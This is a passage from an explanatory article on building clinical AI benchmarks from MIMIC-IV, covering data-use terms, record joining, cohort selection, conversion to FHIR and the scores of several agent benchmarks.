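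The terms are also inconsistent about the sessions. Du and colleagues write in the introduction that "Dataset and code are made publicly available", with a link to GitHub, but the appendices restrict the session files and describe their formal release on PhysioNet as a future step. The GitHub code comes with sample data for people who lack full MIMIC-IV access. Sharing this sample is fine if it comes from the 100 patients whose records PhysioNet publishes openly, but breaks the benchmark's own terms if it comes from the session files. The paper doesn't give the sample's source, but a credentialed user could check by comparing its *subject_id* values with those of the 100 open patients.

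Du and colleagues report even less about how the records reached commercial models. They tested fourteen models, five of them proprietary (two from OpenAI and one each from Anthropic, Google and ByteDance). Whenever a model looks something up in a chart, it receives the result. The judge that scores the answers, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, is also commercial. It receives the true chart values along with each answer, so even a team that ran an open-weight model on its own machines would send patient data out for scoring. The judge scored 36,288 turns across the fourteen models and two languages.

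They write that they followed MIMIC-IV's data-use requirements, and they may well have. But they don't name the services that carried the data or give their retention settings. The service used for ByteDance's model is the hardest to identify, since the model was not available through the four services as PhysioNet described them in 2023. One sentence on services and settings would have shown whether they met the requirements, and every benchmark paper that sends MIMIC-IV records to a commercial model should include one.

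### What the rules cost

The rules have not kept commercial models out of these tests. Qiao and colleagues tested four through APIs, and Stinard's main model was Claude Opus 4.6. The rules are probably harder on small teams, which may lack the money or standing to get a zero-retention contract.

A team that can use only local models can still get results close to those of commercial models. On PhysAssistBench's English version, the open-weight GLM-5 had the highest average score, 69.4%, compared with 68.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, though Claude completed all four turns of a conversation slightly more often. On EHR-RobustGym, the open-weight Kimi-K2.5 came within one point of Gemini 3.1 Pro on answerable questions, but the best untrained open-weight model was about five points behind on unanswerable ones.

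However, the strongest open-weight models need expensive servers, and the smallest ones do much worse. Qwen3.5-4B, which would run on an ordinary laptop, scored 48.7% on PhysAssistBench. A team that only runs models locally also can't test the commercial products that a hospital is most likely to buy, which is a serious limitation if the test is meant to inform that purchase.

Reproducing a score is harder. A credentialed researcher can rebuild the charts with Du and colleagues' scripts, but not the exact conversations, because language models wrote those and would produce different ones on a second run. The researcher therefore needs the gated session files, and GPT-5.4 mini as the judge. Once OpenAI withdraws that model, nobody will be able to repeat the scoring exactly. If PhysioNet's country block covers MIMIC-IV, it also excludes researchers in mainland China, who would be among the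 most likely users of the benchmark's Mandarin half.

### The open demonstration subset

PhysioNet also publishes a small part of MIMIC-IV that anyone can download without training or a signature. *MIMIC-IV Clinical Database Demo on FHIR* (Bennett, Ulrich and colleagues, 2025) provides it in FHIR, a standard format for exchanging patient data between hospital systems. It covers 100 patients and takes up 49.5 MB. The 2025 notice concerns credentialed and restricted data, so a team can send the demo records to any commercial model, publish its test cases with the charts attached, and let anyone repeat the experiment.

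FHIR-AgentBench, a test of how well agents answer questions from FHIR records, takes advantage of this. Its questions come from an earlier set, EHRSQL, and were written for the 100 demonstration patients (Verily, 2025).

The subset is good for debugging software and checking whether an agent can query a hospital database at all, but it is too small for much else. If a model answers one question correctly for 70 of the 100 patients, the margin of error is about nine points either way, while PhysAssistBench's five leading models are only about five points apart in English. Asking more questions about each patient helps less than adding patients would, because the questions draw on the same chart. Rare diseases will mostly be missing, and since the files are public, a model may have seen them in training.

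The FHIR version also has no clinical notes. If the 67-year-old were one of the 100 patients, a test builder could publish her potassium of 5.9 and the 100 days between her admissions, but would have to invent what she told the doctor about her pain.

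## Joining a patient's records and selecting the cases

A test builder with full access can add records that the open subset lacks. The 67-year-old's account of her pain is in her discharge summary, and her first vital signs are in the emergency module. Two more PhysioNet projects may hold her chest X-rays and her electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity). The builder joins these files into one chart, then decides which patients' charts to use. Both steps exclude some patients, and those who remain differ from the hospital's patients as a whole.

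### How the files connect

Discharge summaries are the easiest to join, because each includes the *subject_id* and *hadm_id* of its admission. Emergency visits join the same way if the patient was admitted. If the patient went home instead, the *hadm_id* column is empty, as MIT's *The edstays table* explains. Brown University's guide to MIMIC-IV lists 425,087 emergency visits, of which 203,016 led to an admission, so a join to the hospital tables drops 52% of visits.

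X-rays and ECGs take more work to join. The X-ray list that MIT documents links each image to a patient but not to a visit, so the builder has to match by time. ECGs have the same problem, and their times are unreliable because most ECG machines ran on unsynchronised clocks, according to *MIMIC-IV-ECG* (Gow, Pollard and colleagues, 2023). Its example is a patient with three ECGs and a single admission, which began on 25 August 2113 (a shifted date). One ECG is from 2110, one from six days before the admission and one from about seven hours after it began. Only the last falls within the stay, so matching by time leaves out the ECG from six days earlier, which may have been part of the reason for the admission. PhysioNet's *MIMIC-IV-ECG-Ext-ICD* provides this match ready-made, with diagnosis codes attached.

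Even laboratory results can need matching by time, because millions of them are not linked to any admission, as Hager, Jungmann and colleagues noted in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (2024), which introduced MIMIC-CDM. If the emergency department took the 67-year-old's blood an hour before her official admission, her result of 5.9 could be one of these. Hager's team attached any unlinked result from the day before an admission to that admission, unless the result belonged to a different stay.

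| Joined to the hospital tables | Matched on | What the join keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | Patient and admission numbers | About 77% of admissions in version 2.2, 61% in version 3.1 |
| Emergency visits, 2011–2019 | Patient and admission numbers | 48% of emergency visits |
| Chest X-rays, 2011–2016 | Patient number, then time | 64,588 people, 18% of all patients in version 3.1 |
| ECGs, 2008–2019 | Patient number, then time | Nearly 160,000 people, 44% of all patients in version 3.1 |

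The share with a discharge summary fell between versions because the database added admissions but not their notes. The X-ray figure reflects how the makers selected patients. They listed everyone who came to the emergency department from 2011 to 2016, then collected all of those patients' chest X-rays from the same years. A patient who came in only for planned surgery therefore has no X-rays in the files, even if the hospital took several.

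Joining can also produce two versions of the same fact. Schwethelm and colleagues found 137,035 admissions with a chief complaint (the patient's main reason for coming) in both the triage record and the discharge summary. The two matched exactly in 11% of these admissions and nearly matched in 29%. Triage nurses type a few abbreviated words when the patient arrives, while the doctor who writes the summary has more to say and more time. The triage version is more realistic for testing an AI that is supposed to be meeting the patient for the first time, but it exists for fewer than half of the admissions with a usable summary.

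### Why each join makes a chart more distinctive

Each file joined to a patient's record gives someone who knows the patient another detail to search on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 women of about 67 came in with abdominal pain between 2014 and 2016. If one in five arrived by ambulance, the emergency module narrows the group to 60. If a quarter of those had a chest X-ray during the visit, 15 are left. If one in ten of those had an outpatient ECG the next month, one or two women fit. Real details are correlated, so the group would shrink more slowly.

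Dates add the most information when a patient's records are joined. The 67-year-old's admissions are 100 days apart, and an outpatient ECG and an X-ray on other days would each add another exact interval.

PhysioNet opened the ECG module to everyone after Gow and colleagues removed the cardiologists' free-text reports. Anyone can therefore see the patient numbers for about 800,000 ECGs, and the exact time between each patient's recordings, without signing anything. Someone who knew the dates of a patient's ECGs could perhaps use these intervals to find her *subject_id*, but would still need credentialed access to read the rest of her chart. A test builder can't change that, but can leave any file that the test doesn't use out of the published cases.

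### The usual filters

Most builders start by requiring certain sections in the discharge summary. Requiring the patient's history or allergies excludes few cases, because Schwethelm and colleagues found these sections in nearly 99% of usable summaries. Notable test results are present in only 80%.

Many builders also keep only one admission per patient, so that a few frequently readmitted patients don't dominate the test. This rule alone would discard 59% of admissions if applied to all of MIMIC-IV. It also makes the test less realistic. If only the 67-year-old's March admission is kept, the case can't be used to test whether a doctor in June would have looked up her earlier potassium. The published case also no longer shows the 100 days, which is a small gain for privacy.

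Billing codes are so fine-grained that they need to be grouped by diagnosis, but they are only a rough guide to why someone came to the hospital. For MIMIC-CDM, Hager and colleagues used them only to make an initial selection. They then read the list of diagnoses in each summary and kept the patient only if one of their four diseases was listed first. They excluded anyone who had two of the four.

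Time windows vary a great deal:

- *MDS-ED*, a dataset that joins ECGs, emergency records and hospital diagnoses, uses only the first 1.5 hours after arrival, according to *Enhancing clinical decision support with physiological waveforms* (2024).
- Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, take test results from 24 hours before admission to 24 hours after and keep the first of each.
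- MIMIC-CDM runs from the day before admission to the end of the stay, again keeping the first of each laboratory test.

The MIMIC-CDM rule of using each test's first value does not always limit the agent to early results. It does for tests that doctors ran on arrival, but if they first ordered a test on the fifth day because of something they had learned by then, the agent can still have that result at once.

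The last common filter removes cases whose records state the diagnosis. Hager and colleagues dropped every patient whose history mentioned the disease. Most of these patients had been transferred from other hospitals, where the diagnosis was already known. They kept only the findings from each radiology report, since the conclusion often gave the diagnosis. They replaced any remaining mentions with the same three underscores that hide names, so a reader can't tell whether the underscores hide a diagnosis or an identifying detail such as a town. Some hints remain after the disease's name is removed, and Zhu and colleagues found that models still diagnosed far more easily from such texts than from triage information.

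### One cohort, step by step

Zhu and colleagues built their cohort to audit other benchmarks, and followed the published method of one of them, DiagGym, fairly closely. Their numbers therefore give a reasonable idea of what such methods discard. They started from MIMIC-IV 3.1 and the discharge summaries, and kept emergency or urgent admissions whose summary had a history, a physical examination and a discharge diagnosis.

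| Stage | Cases | Share of the group it was drawn from |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible admissions | 264,058 | |
| Final cohort | 27,489 | 10.4% |
| Test cases (the rest are for training and validation) | 2,747 | 10% |
| Test cases with a triage record | 1,635 | 60% |
| Test cases with a usable summary | 1,760 | 64% |
| Test cases with both | 1,053 | 38% |

The first two rows differ because of several exclusions. Zhu and colleagues removed injuries and mental disorders. They also removed transfers and admissions after a procedure, because these patients' diagnoses are often known before they arrive. They kept one admission per patient, took the 50 most common diagnosis groups and capped each at 600 cases. Finally, they removed patients whose only recorded examination was at discharge and those whose diagnosis a language model classified as already known.

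They give no count after each exclusion, but the cap must account for most of the loss. Fifty groups of at most 600 allow no more than 30,000 admissions, so the cap alone would remove at least 89% of those eligible. The final cohort is only about 2,500 short of 30,000.

The last three rows show the effect of requiring two things from the same patient. A "usable summary" is a short account of the patient before arrival that a language model wrote from the record and that passed a check that it didn't state the diagnosis. The model was told to leave the diagnosis out, but about a third of its summaries failed the check. The two requirements are nearly independent. If they were completely independent, about 1,048 cases would meet both, and 1,053 do. The pass rates therefore multiply, and a third requirement of the same kind would cut the set to about 650. If the training and validation cases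 passed at the same rate, about 10,500 cases in the full cohort would meet both requirements, or 4% of the eligible admissions.

This selection probably does little harm to Zhu and colleagues' study, which compared different descriptions of the same patients. One of the gaps they measured barely changed when they restricted the comparison to admissions with a triage record. The selection matters more when a benchmark's score is meant to estimate how a model would perform on a hospital's ordinary patients.

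### What a cap does to how common diseases are

A cap on cases per disease makes common and uncommon diseases about equally frequent, which changes how well a model appears to perform. In an invented example, a hospital sees 1,900 patients with pneumonia and 100 with a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). A model recognises 90% of the embolisms and mistakes 5% of the pneumonias for embolisms.

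On all 2,000 patients, the model makes 90 correct embolism diagnoses and 95 wrong ones, so fewer than half are correct. If each disease is capped at 100 cases, the same model makes 90 correct embolism diagnoses and 5 wrong ones, so 95% are correct. A doctor who relied on the second figure would trust the model far too much.

Caps are still sensible because, without them, a few common conditions would fill most of the test and leave too few cases of anything else to measure. A builder can correct for the cap by publishing the accuracy for each disease and the number of cases before capping. Readers can then estimate overall accuracy on the hospital's actual mix of patients by averaging the accuracies, weighted by each disease's share of those patients. This estimate covers only diseases in the test, which excludes all groups outside the 50 most common.

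### Who is left after the joins

Joining the records over-represents patients with a lot of documentation, who tend to be sicker. *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* drew 2,000 cases from the emergency data joined to the notes. Triage nurses grade patients from 1 (most urgent) to 5, and the set has few patients at level 4 and none at level 5. The join is a likelier explanation than the paper's, which is that this is expected for an emergency department. Most people with minor complaints go home, and the discharge summaries come mainly from hospital stays. The set therefore barely tests whether a model orders unnecessary scans for minor complaints, such as a CT scan for a sprained ankle.

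Requiring test results also skews the selection of cases. MIMIC-CDM leaves out patients with no laboratory tests or no abdominal imaging, so it includes no one whose surgeon was confident enough to remove an appendix without a scan. The missing patients may be easier or harder to diagnose than the others, but an AI would have to decide on them with less information.

This selection also increases the privacy risk, because the charts that pass every filter are usually the longest, and a longer chart contains more details that could identify the patient.

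### MIMIC-CDM and its scores

MIMIC-CDM, released in July 2024, contains 2,400 patients, of whom 957 had appendicitis, 648 cholecystitis, 538 pancreatitis and 257 diverticulitis. Hager and colleagues extracted the history and examination by splitting each discharge summary at its headings, and took 138,788 laboratory results and 5,959 radiology reports from the other files. They also compiled a dictionary of test synonyms so that an agent could request a test by any of its usual names.

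The study tested only open models, because the researchers understood the data agreement to rule out commercial ones. Three versions of Llama 2, Meta's open model of the time, averaged 59% to 68% when they received all the information at once and 46% to 55% when they had to request it step by step. Four hospital doctors read 80 of the cases with all the information supplied. The trainees in Germany averaged 87.5%, and a more senior American doctor scored 92.5%.

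Newer models have closed that gap. Schwethelm and colleagues repeated the version with all the information supplied, and the best model, Qwen3.6 35B, reached 90.4%. Even Qwen3.5 2B, with about one thirty-fifth as many parameters as the Llama models, scored 82.0%. The doctors read far fewer cases, so the comparison with them is approximate. Supplying everything makes the task easier than diagnosis usually is, since the treating doctors had already chosen which tests to run.

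Researchers still use the dataset. *Thinking Like a Clinician* (Lv, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tests a diagnostic agent on it and on a similar set of 4,761 MIMIC-IV cases covering 20 heart and circulatory diseases.

### MIMIC-Note-Extract and its scores

Schwethelm and colleagues converted 300,720 of the 331,793 discharge summaries into tables so that later teams would not have to split them up. They used fixed rules for simple sections, such as the patient's sex, and Google's Gemini models for complicated ones, such as drug lists. The fees totaled €1,895. De-identification had blanked out parts of some headings, so "Discharge ___" could introduce either the patient's condition or the place she went next. The order of the sections usually showed which was meant, but people had to sort out 5,461 cases by hand.

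Three doctors checked the extraction in 171 cases per section. Between 92.2% and 99.8% of the items were correct, depending on the section. Most errors were omissions, and only 14 of the 13,744 items they judged were invented.

Those figures suit a study of 300,000 admissions, but a benchmark uses one patient at a time, and the extraction was less accurate per patient. Only 72.8% of past medical histories and 80.7% of physical examinations were correct in every item. An agent that reads a patient's full past history in this benchmark will therefore get a list with a mistake about one time in four. A typical list has about a dozen items, so most of these mistakes probably don't affect the diagnosis, but nobody has checked how many do.

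Schwethelm and colleagues built their benchmark from admissions with a clear primary diagnosis and enough recorded evidence. They drew 10,000 of the 27,963 that qualified. Nine of the 19 diseases, including pneumonia and pulmonary embolism, have 730 or 731 cases each. The rarest, spontaneous bacterial peritonitis (an infection of the fluid in the abdomen), has 67. The selection evened out the disease frequencies, as a cap on cases per disease would.

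The agent receives the patient's demographics, the chief complaint and the names of all 19 diseases, and has up to ten rounds of requests before it must answer. Models tested on MIMIC-CDM did not receive a list of diseases, which is one reason not to compare the two sets of scores directly. The best model on the new benchmark, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 87.9% and made about seven requests per case.

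An agent can score well without investigating the patient properly. When Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite used more reasoning, its accuracy rose from 81.9% to 84.2%, while its requests fell from about seven per case to fewer than four. The share of pancreatitis cases in which it obtained at least one result from every relevant category of blood test fell from 79% to 47%. One of those categories shows how severe the disease is, which a doctor on a ward would need to know as well as the diagnosis.

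## Converting MIMIC-IV to FHIR and other formats

An agent tested on MIMIC-CDM or MIMIC-Note-Extract requests results through tools that researchers wrote for that one test. In a hospital, it would more likely access the chart through FHIR, which splits a chart into small records called resources. Each resource has a type, such as Patient, Encounter (a visit or stay) or Observation (a measurement), and refers to related resources by their identifiers. A program can query a FHIR server for, for example, all of one patient's Observations since Monday.

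MIMIC-IV comes as database tables in a layout designed for research, so an agent that queries them directly has to write SQL specific to that layout. Test builders convert the tables to FHIR so that the agent gets data in the format it would encounter in practice. Synthetic patients in FHIR were already available, but Bennett and colleagues point out that Synthea, the best-known generator, was not designed to reproduce the odd entries found in real hospital records.

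### Which tables become which resources

Bennett, Ulrich and colleagues (2023) describe the conversion in *MIMIC-IV on FHIR*. They first wrote profiles, which are standard resource types with extra rules for a local setting. They then used SQL scripts to rearrange the tables to fit the profiles, and checked the results with a FHIR server before publication. Version 2.0 of MIMIC-IV, together with the emergency data, became about 584 million resources for 315,460 patients. Intensive care charting accounts for 330 million of these resources and laboratory results for 124 million. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives the total as 5.84 million.

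PhysioNet's current full release, which Bennett, Wiedekopf and colleagues (2024) also call *MIMIC-IV on FHIR*, uses MIMIC-IV version 2.2, so it has no admissions from 2020 to 2022.

| MIMIC-IV data | FHIR resource | What happens in the conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Patient | The name becomes "Patient_" plus the *subject_id* |
| Admissions, transfers, emergency and ICU stays | Encounter | Each care unit becomes a Location that the stay refers to |
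| Billing diagnoses | Condition | The billing codes stay the same |
| Laboratory results | Observation and Specimen | The hospital's own test codes stay the same |
| Microbiology cultures | Up to three linked types of Observation | Test, organism and antibiotic results separate |
| Prescriptions | MedicationRequest | Drugs ordered together become one mixture |
| Pharmacy records | MedicationDispense | Each refers back to the request |
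| Drug administration | MedicationAdministration | Ward and ICU doses have separate profiles |
| ICU charting | Observation | The hospital's own codes stay the same |

Some MIMIC-IV data fit FHIR badly. FHIR requires a status for many resources, and the converters entered "unknown" where MIMIC-IV has none. They also had to estimate each patient's birth date, which MIMIC-IV's makers had deliberately removed, from the patient's age and the shifted date of a stay. The 67-year-old, whose first admission falls in the shifted year 2151, gets a birth date in about 2084. The estimate is less accurate for patients over 89, because MIMIC-IV hides their real ages.

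Microbiology results are awkward to use because they are spread across linked records. To learn whether an antibiotic would work against the bacteria in a patient's blood, an agent has to go from the test to the organism and then to the antibiotic result. Drug records should also link request, dispensing and administration, but some steps are missing because departments adopted electronic systems at different times.

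Where FHIR had no suitable field, Bennett and colleagues added an extension, which the standard allows. They needed only two, one for the urgency of a laboratory test and one for the dilution in an antibiotic test. Williams, Kienast and colleagues (2023), in *A Standardized Clinical Data Harmonization Pipeline for Scalable AI Application Deployment (FHIR-DHP)*, converted 12 MIMIC-IV tables and excluded any feature without a FHIR equivalent. The resulting resources are simpler, but tests built on them can't cover the excluded features.

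The biggest omission from Bennett and colleagues' version is the free text in the discharge summaries and radiology reports. They also did not convert the linked chest X-rays and bedside waveforms. It is unclear whether the release includes the chief complaint from triage. The implementation guide on the MIMIC website lists it among the emergency observations, but PhysioNet's description of the release mentions only pain and heart rhythm in that category.

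### Local codes and standard vocabularies

A shared format helps little if each hospital uses its own code for potassium. Health systems therefore use standard vocabularies: ICD for diagnoses, LOINC for laboratory tests and other measurements, SNOMED CT for clinical terms in general, and RxNorm for drugs. MIMIC-IV's diagnoses already have ICD codes, and the converters used SNOMED CT to record that triage took place.

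Bennett and colleagues left the hospital's codes for laboratory tests and ICU charting as they were. MIMIC (2022) lists 2,982 codes for ICU charting alone. They wanted to reproduce the source faithfully and hoped to add translations in later work. That is reasonable for an archive, but it makes the data less like the output of a US hospital. The *US Core Implementation Guide* from HL7, the organisation behind FHIR, requires laboratory results to have a LOINC code if one is available.

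At least some of the emergency department vital signs do have LOINC codes, so an agent that searches by standard code could find a patient's emergency readings and miss the ICU readings from a few hours later.

### One potassium result in both forms

The 67-year-old's potassium of 5.9 starts as one row in the laboratory table. The row below is invented, but its columns have the same meanings as in MIMIC's *labevents*. The FHIR fields follow the MIMIC website's example of a converted bilirubin result and the profile that MIMIC (2024) publishes for laboratory results.

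| Table column | Her row | FHIR Observation field |
|---|---|---|
| *labevent_id* | A number unique to this row | *identifier* |
| *subject_id* | Her patient number | *subject*, a reference to her Patient resource |
| *hadm_id* | The number of her first admission | *encounter*, a reference to that stay |
| *specimen_id* | The number of the blood sample | *specimen*, a reference to a Specimen resource |
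| *itemid* | The hospital's number for potassium | *code*, with the same number and the name of the test |
| *charttime* | 2 October 2151, 14:20 | *effectiveDateTime*, with a time zone added |
| *storetime* | 2 October 2151, 15:05 | *issued* |
| *valuenum* and *valueuom* | 5.9 and mmol/L | *valueQuantity* |
| *ref_range_lower* and *ref_range_upper* | 3.5 and 5.0 | *referenceRange* |
| *flag* | Abnormal | *interpretation* |
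| *priority* | STAT (urgent) | An extension |
| *order_provider_id* | An anonymous code for the doctor | None in the official example |

The table identifies the test only by a number, which a researcher looks up in a second table. Every FHIR result also includes the test's name, so it can be understood on its own. The FHIR version takes up more space, however. The 100 demonstration patients take up 130 MB as database tables, 976 MB as FHIR resources in the same database software, and 6,383 MB once a full FHIR server has loaded them.

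The FHIR version also has a status, which is "final" in the official example, although the laboratory table has no status column. On a live system, a result can first appear as preliminary and change later. An agent tested on converted data would never encounter, for example, a potassium of 5.9 that the laboratory corrects to 4.4 half an hour later.

An agent is most likely to go wrong with the *code* field. The LOINC code for potassium in serum or plasma is 2823-3, but an agent that searches the converted chart for that code finds nothing, and might conclude that nobody tested the patient's potassium. The *encounter* field can cause similar trouble, because some results have no admission number. As of version 2.1, searching by stay would miss about 1.2 million of the 59.3 million results whose times fall within a stay.

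The conversion makes little difference to privacy. The FHIR files keep the shifted dates, the 100 days between admissions, and the *subject_id*, so anyone who could pick out the patient from the tables could also do so from these files. Leaving out the notes removes some risk, but a test builder who needs them will add them back.

### What validation checks

Bennett and colleagues sent every resource to a FHIR server, one patient at a time, and the server returned errors for any that broke the profiles' rules. It checked for unknown codes, references to resources that don't exist, and data in the wrong field. One later error was that the unit "TPN Bag" (a bag of intravenous nutrition) was missing from the list of allowed units. The 2024 release fixed that and many similar faults.

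Checking the 915,281 demonstration resources took 112 minutes, while generating them took 50 seconds. At that speed, checking all 584 million would take about seven weeks on one machine.

The server enforced the converters' own rules, so a resource that passes matches MIMIC's profiles but may not comply with US Core. Validation also doesn't check medical accuracy. A potassium of 59 would pass as easily as 5.9, as long as it was a number with a permitted unit. This is an advantage for a test meant to include the errors in real charts, since the conversion preserves them.

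### OMOP and MEDS

Two other common formats are better suited to research than to testing hospital agents. One is OMOP (Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership), a set of standard tables that lets researchers run the same query at many hospitals. Converting data to OMOP involves translating local codes into standard ones, but the originals can be kept in a separate column. Bennett and colleagues cite a preliminary OMOP version of MIMIC-IV from 2021 that covers the demonstration data.

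The patient's potassium result of 5.9 would become a row in OMOP's measurement table, with its unit, normal range and a standard code for potassium. That table has one time per measurement and no column for urgency, so the converter must choose between 14:20, when staff took the blood, and 15:05, when the result came back. If the row stores 14:20, a test that releases data by timestamp gives the agent the result 45 minutes before her doctors had it. FHIR keeps both times. OMOP assigns zero to a local code with no standard equivalent, so a search by standard code misses it.

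MEDS, the Medical Event Data Standard, is much sparser than FHIR. Machine-learning researchers designed it for training models on long patient histories. Each event is a row with a patient, a time, a code and, where there is one, a value. The code doesn't have to be mapped to a standard vocabulary. Links such as the one between a result and its blood sample are lost unless the converter adds extra columns for them. This is enough to train a model to predict what happens next to a patient, but an agent that reads MEDS files doesn't work with the systems it would use on a ward.

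FHIR works well for one patient at a time but badly for questions about thousands of patients. Bennett and colleagues suggest keeping it as an archive from which software produces formats more convenient for analysis.

### FHIR-AgentBench

*FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on the demonstration patients using 2,931 questions from EHRSQL, which draws on questions from more than 200 healthcare workers. Each question concerns a single patient. A typical one asks when a patient's respiratory rate first fell below 23 on a given day.

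EHRSQL used a tidied copy of MIMIC-IV, with drug names in lower case and dates moved to a fixed year. To produce the answers, Lee and colleagues restored the original spellings and dates in the queries and ran them on the raw database. They also recorded which FHIR resources each answer depends on. About 24% of the questions have an empty answer because nothing in the chart matches, and the team deliberately kept these questions.

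Four in five of the benchmark's questions depend on two resources or fewer, though one depends on 2,257. The difficulty is finding the right resources, because an average chart has about 9,000 and takes up about 3 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read). The team limited every model to 32,000 tokens at a time, enough for only about 100 resources.

The demonstration patients' charts are also unusually long, averaging about 9,200 resources each, compared with about 1,900 across the full database. The amount of ICU charting suggests that most or all of the 100 patients were in intensive care, although Bennett and colleagues call them a random sample of MIMIC-IV. The benchmark is therefore harder than searching an ordinary patient's chart.

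Lee and colleagues built five kinds of agent from three tools. One tool runs FHIR queries that the agent writes, another, the retriever, fetches all of a patient's resources of one type, and the third runs Python code that the agent writes. Single-turn agents get one attempt at fetching data, while multi-turn agents can look at the results and try again. The table gives the scores for OpenAI's o4-mini. Precision is the share of fetched resources that the question needed, and recall is the share of needed resources that the agent fetched.

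| Agent design | Precision | Recall | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn, own queries | 0.46 | 0.43 | 25% |
| Single-turn, retriever | 0.41 | 0.58 | 22% |
| Single-turn, retriever and code | 0.41 | 0.58 | 33% |
| Multi-turn, retriever | 0.33 | 0.71 | 20% |
| Multi-turn, retriever and code | 0.35 | 0.68 | 50% |

Using code made the largest difference, probably because a program can filter thousands of resources, too many to fit in the model's context. The choice of model mattered less. With the best design, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 44%, Llama 3.3 46% and Qwen3 47%. Another model graded the answers, and its grades matched human grades in 97% of 500 checks.

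Since 24% of the questions have an empty answer, an agent that always replied "no record found" would get about 24%, a higher score than two of the five designs got. Results also varied greatly by type of data. The single-turn agent with only a retriever answered 88% of questions about hospital stays but 2% of questions about Observations, which include laboratory results and are the largest group in the benchmark.

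The errors mostly came from the structure of FHIR:

- Asked how often staff had recorded a patient's ostomy output (waste collected through a surgical opening), an agent searched the Procedure resources and answered 0. The 68 entries were Observations.
- An agent counted no prescriptions for famotidine, a stomach drug, because it looked for the name in the request. The request only refers to a separate Medication resource that has the name.
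- Some agents counted every Encounter as a hospital admission, although an ICU stay is an Encounter within another one.
- For the question about respiratory rate, an agent searched by the LOINC code, 9279-1. The chart had a reading of 21 under the hospital's code, 220210, so the agent reported that there was none.

Lee and colleagues count the last of these as an overly specific query. Searching for the standard code is sensible, though, and the query would probably have worked on a hospital server that follows US Core. The benchmark rewards agents for the useful habit of checking which codes a server actually uses, but it also penalises them for a gap that the conversion left.

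The 50% figure is out of date as a measure of what AI can do. All four models are from 2025 or earlier, and the 32,000-token limit was strict even then. Lee and colleagues also expect agents to do better with a fuller description of the data structure. None of the five designs queried the original tables, so the study can't separate the difficulty of FHIR from that of the questions. EHRSQL's SQL queries would make a comparison with the original tables fairly easy to run.

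### Language models as converters

Bennett and colleagues mapped each MIMIC-IV column to FHIR by hand. A hospital would have to do the same for its own database. Riquelme-Tornel, Costa del Amo and Martínez-Costa (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Standardizing Clinical Data*, tested whether a language model could do this work instead. They gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 the names and descriptions of 65 columns from 17 MIMIC-IV tables and asked for the matching FHIR fields. The answer key was Bennett and colleagues' mapping, updated to a newer version of FHIR. The prompts contained no patient values, so the test avoided PhysioNet's restrictions on sending records to outside services.

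With full documentation, the best GPT-4o set-up put 80.6% of the 65 columns in the right field, or all but about 12 or 13, averaged over five runs. The best Llama set-up put 69.5% in the right field. In nearly all of its errors, GPT-4o chose the right part of FHIR but the wrong field, such as the end of an ICU stay instead of the start.

The team then removed the table descriptions and shuffled all the columns together to imitate a badly documented database. When the system looked up each column separately, its top five candidates included a suitable resource type for only half of the columns. Grouping related columns before the lookup raised this to 94%. It also raised GPT-4o's final accuracy from 54.9% to 76.8%, while Llama's stayed below 60%.

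These scores probably overstate the models' accuracy. The models could suggest three fields for each column, and the column counted as correct if any of the three was right. The team left out columns that Bennett and colleagues had not mapped, which are presumably among the hardest. The 17 tables also don't include laboratory results or the main ICU charting table, which together produce 78% of the resources, so the study didn't test potassium. The reference mapping has been public since 2022, so it may have been in the models' training data. But both models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

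A mapping error is more serious than an error in one chart because it affects every patient. If a model confuses the start and end of an ICU stay, every ICU stay in the converted data is wrong, and the FHIR server would accept the result because both fields take a date. But a person has only 65 mapping decisions to check. Williams and colleagues had their mapping checked independently by two people, who found only slight discrepancies. Having a model draft the mapping and people check it seems sensible, and Riquelme-Tornel and colleagues recommend much the same.

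### Turning case reports into FHIR

MIMIC-IV's notes would be harder to convert, because their prose would have to be turned into coded resources. *MedCase-Structured* (Bui Muti, Dulout and Fu, 2026) gives the best indication of how that might go, though it doesn't use MIMIC-IV. It started from about 14,500 diagnostic cases based on published case reports. Claude Sonnet 4 extracted the findings from each case and wrote them as FHIR, while a program checked its codes against standard vocabularies and sent errors back for repair.

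Bui Muti and colleagues excluded every case that mentioned imaging, which was 88% of the total. The pipeline converted 1,408 (82.5%) of the remaining cases, so fewer than one case in ten made it into the dataset.

Most failures came from the codes. The checks found 183 invented LOINC codes and 126 invented RxNorm codes. Some of these came from phrases that have no single code, such as "septic workup", which covers several tests. In 103 other instances, the text named only a class of drug, such as "oral antibiotics". MIMIC-IV's discharge summaries contain many similar phrases, so anyone converting them should expect the same problem.

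Bui Muti and colleagues then asked three models to diagnose 95 test cases, once from the original text and once from the FHIR version. Accuracy was lower on FHIR in all nine comparisons, by about 12 percentage points on average. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 65.3% to 61.1% with no worked examples, and from 74.7% to 51.6% with one. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 69.5% to 54.7% with one example.

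With only 95 cases, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the size of the drop is uncertain even though its direction is consistent. The cause is also unclear. The conversion keeps only what the first step extracted, and a later step deletes wording that hints at the diagnosis. The FHIR version may therefore contain less evidence than the text, which could explain some of the drop regardless of format. A fairer comparison would turn the finished FHIR records back into plain sentences and test the models on those.

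### Is a converted database like a live hospital system?

Bui Muti and colleagues object that MIMIC-IV on FHIR is a retrospective transformation and did not come out of a working clinical system. The objection is correct, and it matters most where an agent's success depends on details that the converters supplied or left out. A real server would have standard laboratory codes wherever they were available, results that change from preliminary to final, and clinical notes alongside the measurements. An agent on a ward may also have to place orders, while FHIR-AgentBench only asks questions. (MedAgentBench, another FHIR test that Lee and colleagues describe, does include simulated orders.)

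The objection matters less for the content of the charts, because the potassium values, missing doses and implausible entries came from a real hospital and the conversion kept them. Live systems also vary, since US Core asks for a LOINC code only if one is available and hospitals add their own extensions. An agent will therefore need to handle unfamiliar local codes at some hospitals. MedCase-Structured is less like a live system than MIMIC-IV on FHIR is, because a language model wrote its resources from published case reports.

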